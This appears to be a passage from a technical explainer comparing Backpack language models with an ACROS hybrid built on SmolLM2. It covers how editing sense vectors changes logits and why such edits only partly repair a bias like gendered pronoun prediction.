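logits = EᵀB_i + g Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij EᵀC(x_j)_ℓ

The second part keeps the Backpack's guarantee about edits. Replacing C with C′ changes the logits by exactly g α Eᵀ(C′ − C), and the change always has the same direction. The first part comes from an ordinary Transformer, which has already mixed information from the whole prefix. We can learn nothing about that part from the sense vectors and their weights.

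If all its sense vectors were deleted, a Backpack would give every token a logit of zero, so all tokens would be equally likely. An ACROS model would instead turn back into the original SmolLM2, with almost the same perplexity.

This also makes the repairs that Backpacks were meant to allow less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The CEO believes that" the original Transformer gives "he" a logit 2 higher than "she", and the sense vectors of "CEO" add 0.03 to that gap. Deleting those sense vectors removes only the 0.03.

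An editor could write a new sense vector for "CEO" that favours "she" strongly enough to cancel the whole gap. But the correction and the bias would come from separate parts of the model and vary separately. In another sentence, the Transformer's bias toward "he" might be only 0.5 while the sense vector's weight stays the same, and the edit would then produce a bias of 1.5 toward "she". Halving a biased sense vector in a Backpack avoids this problem because the bias and its correction share the same weight.

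A correction that varies separately from the bias can still be useful. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues improved GPT-J's predictions by adding the changes from an edited Backpack, and an edited ACROS model would work similarly. Sense finetuning could train the new vectors, since the gradient still passes through fixed weights. Cruz and Aji didn't try this, nor did they test ACROS on gender bias or correcting facts.
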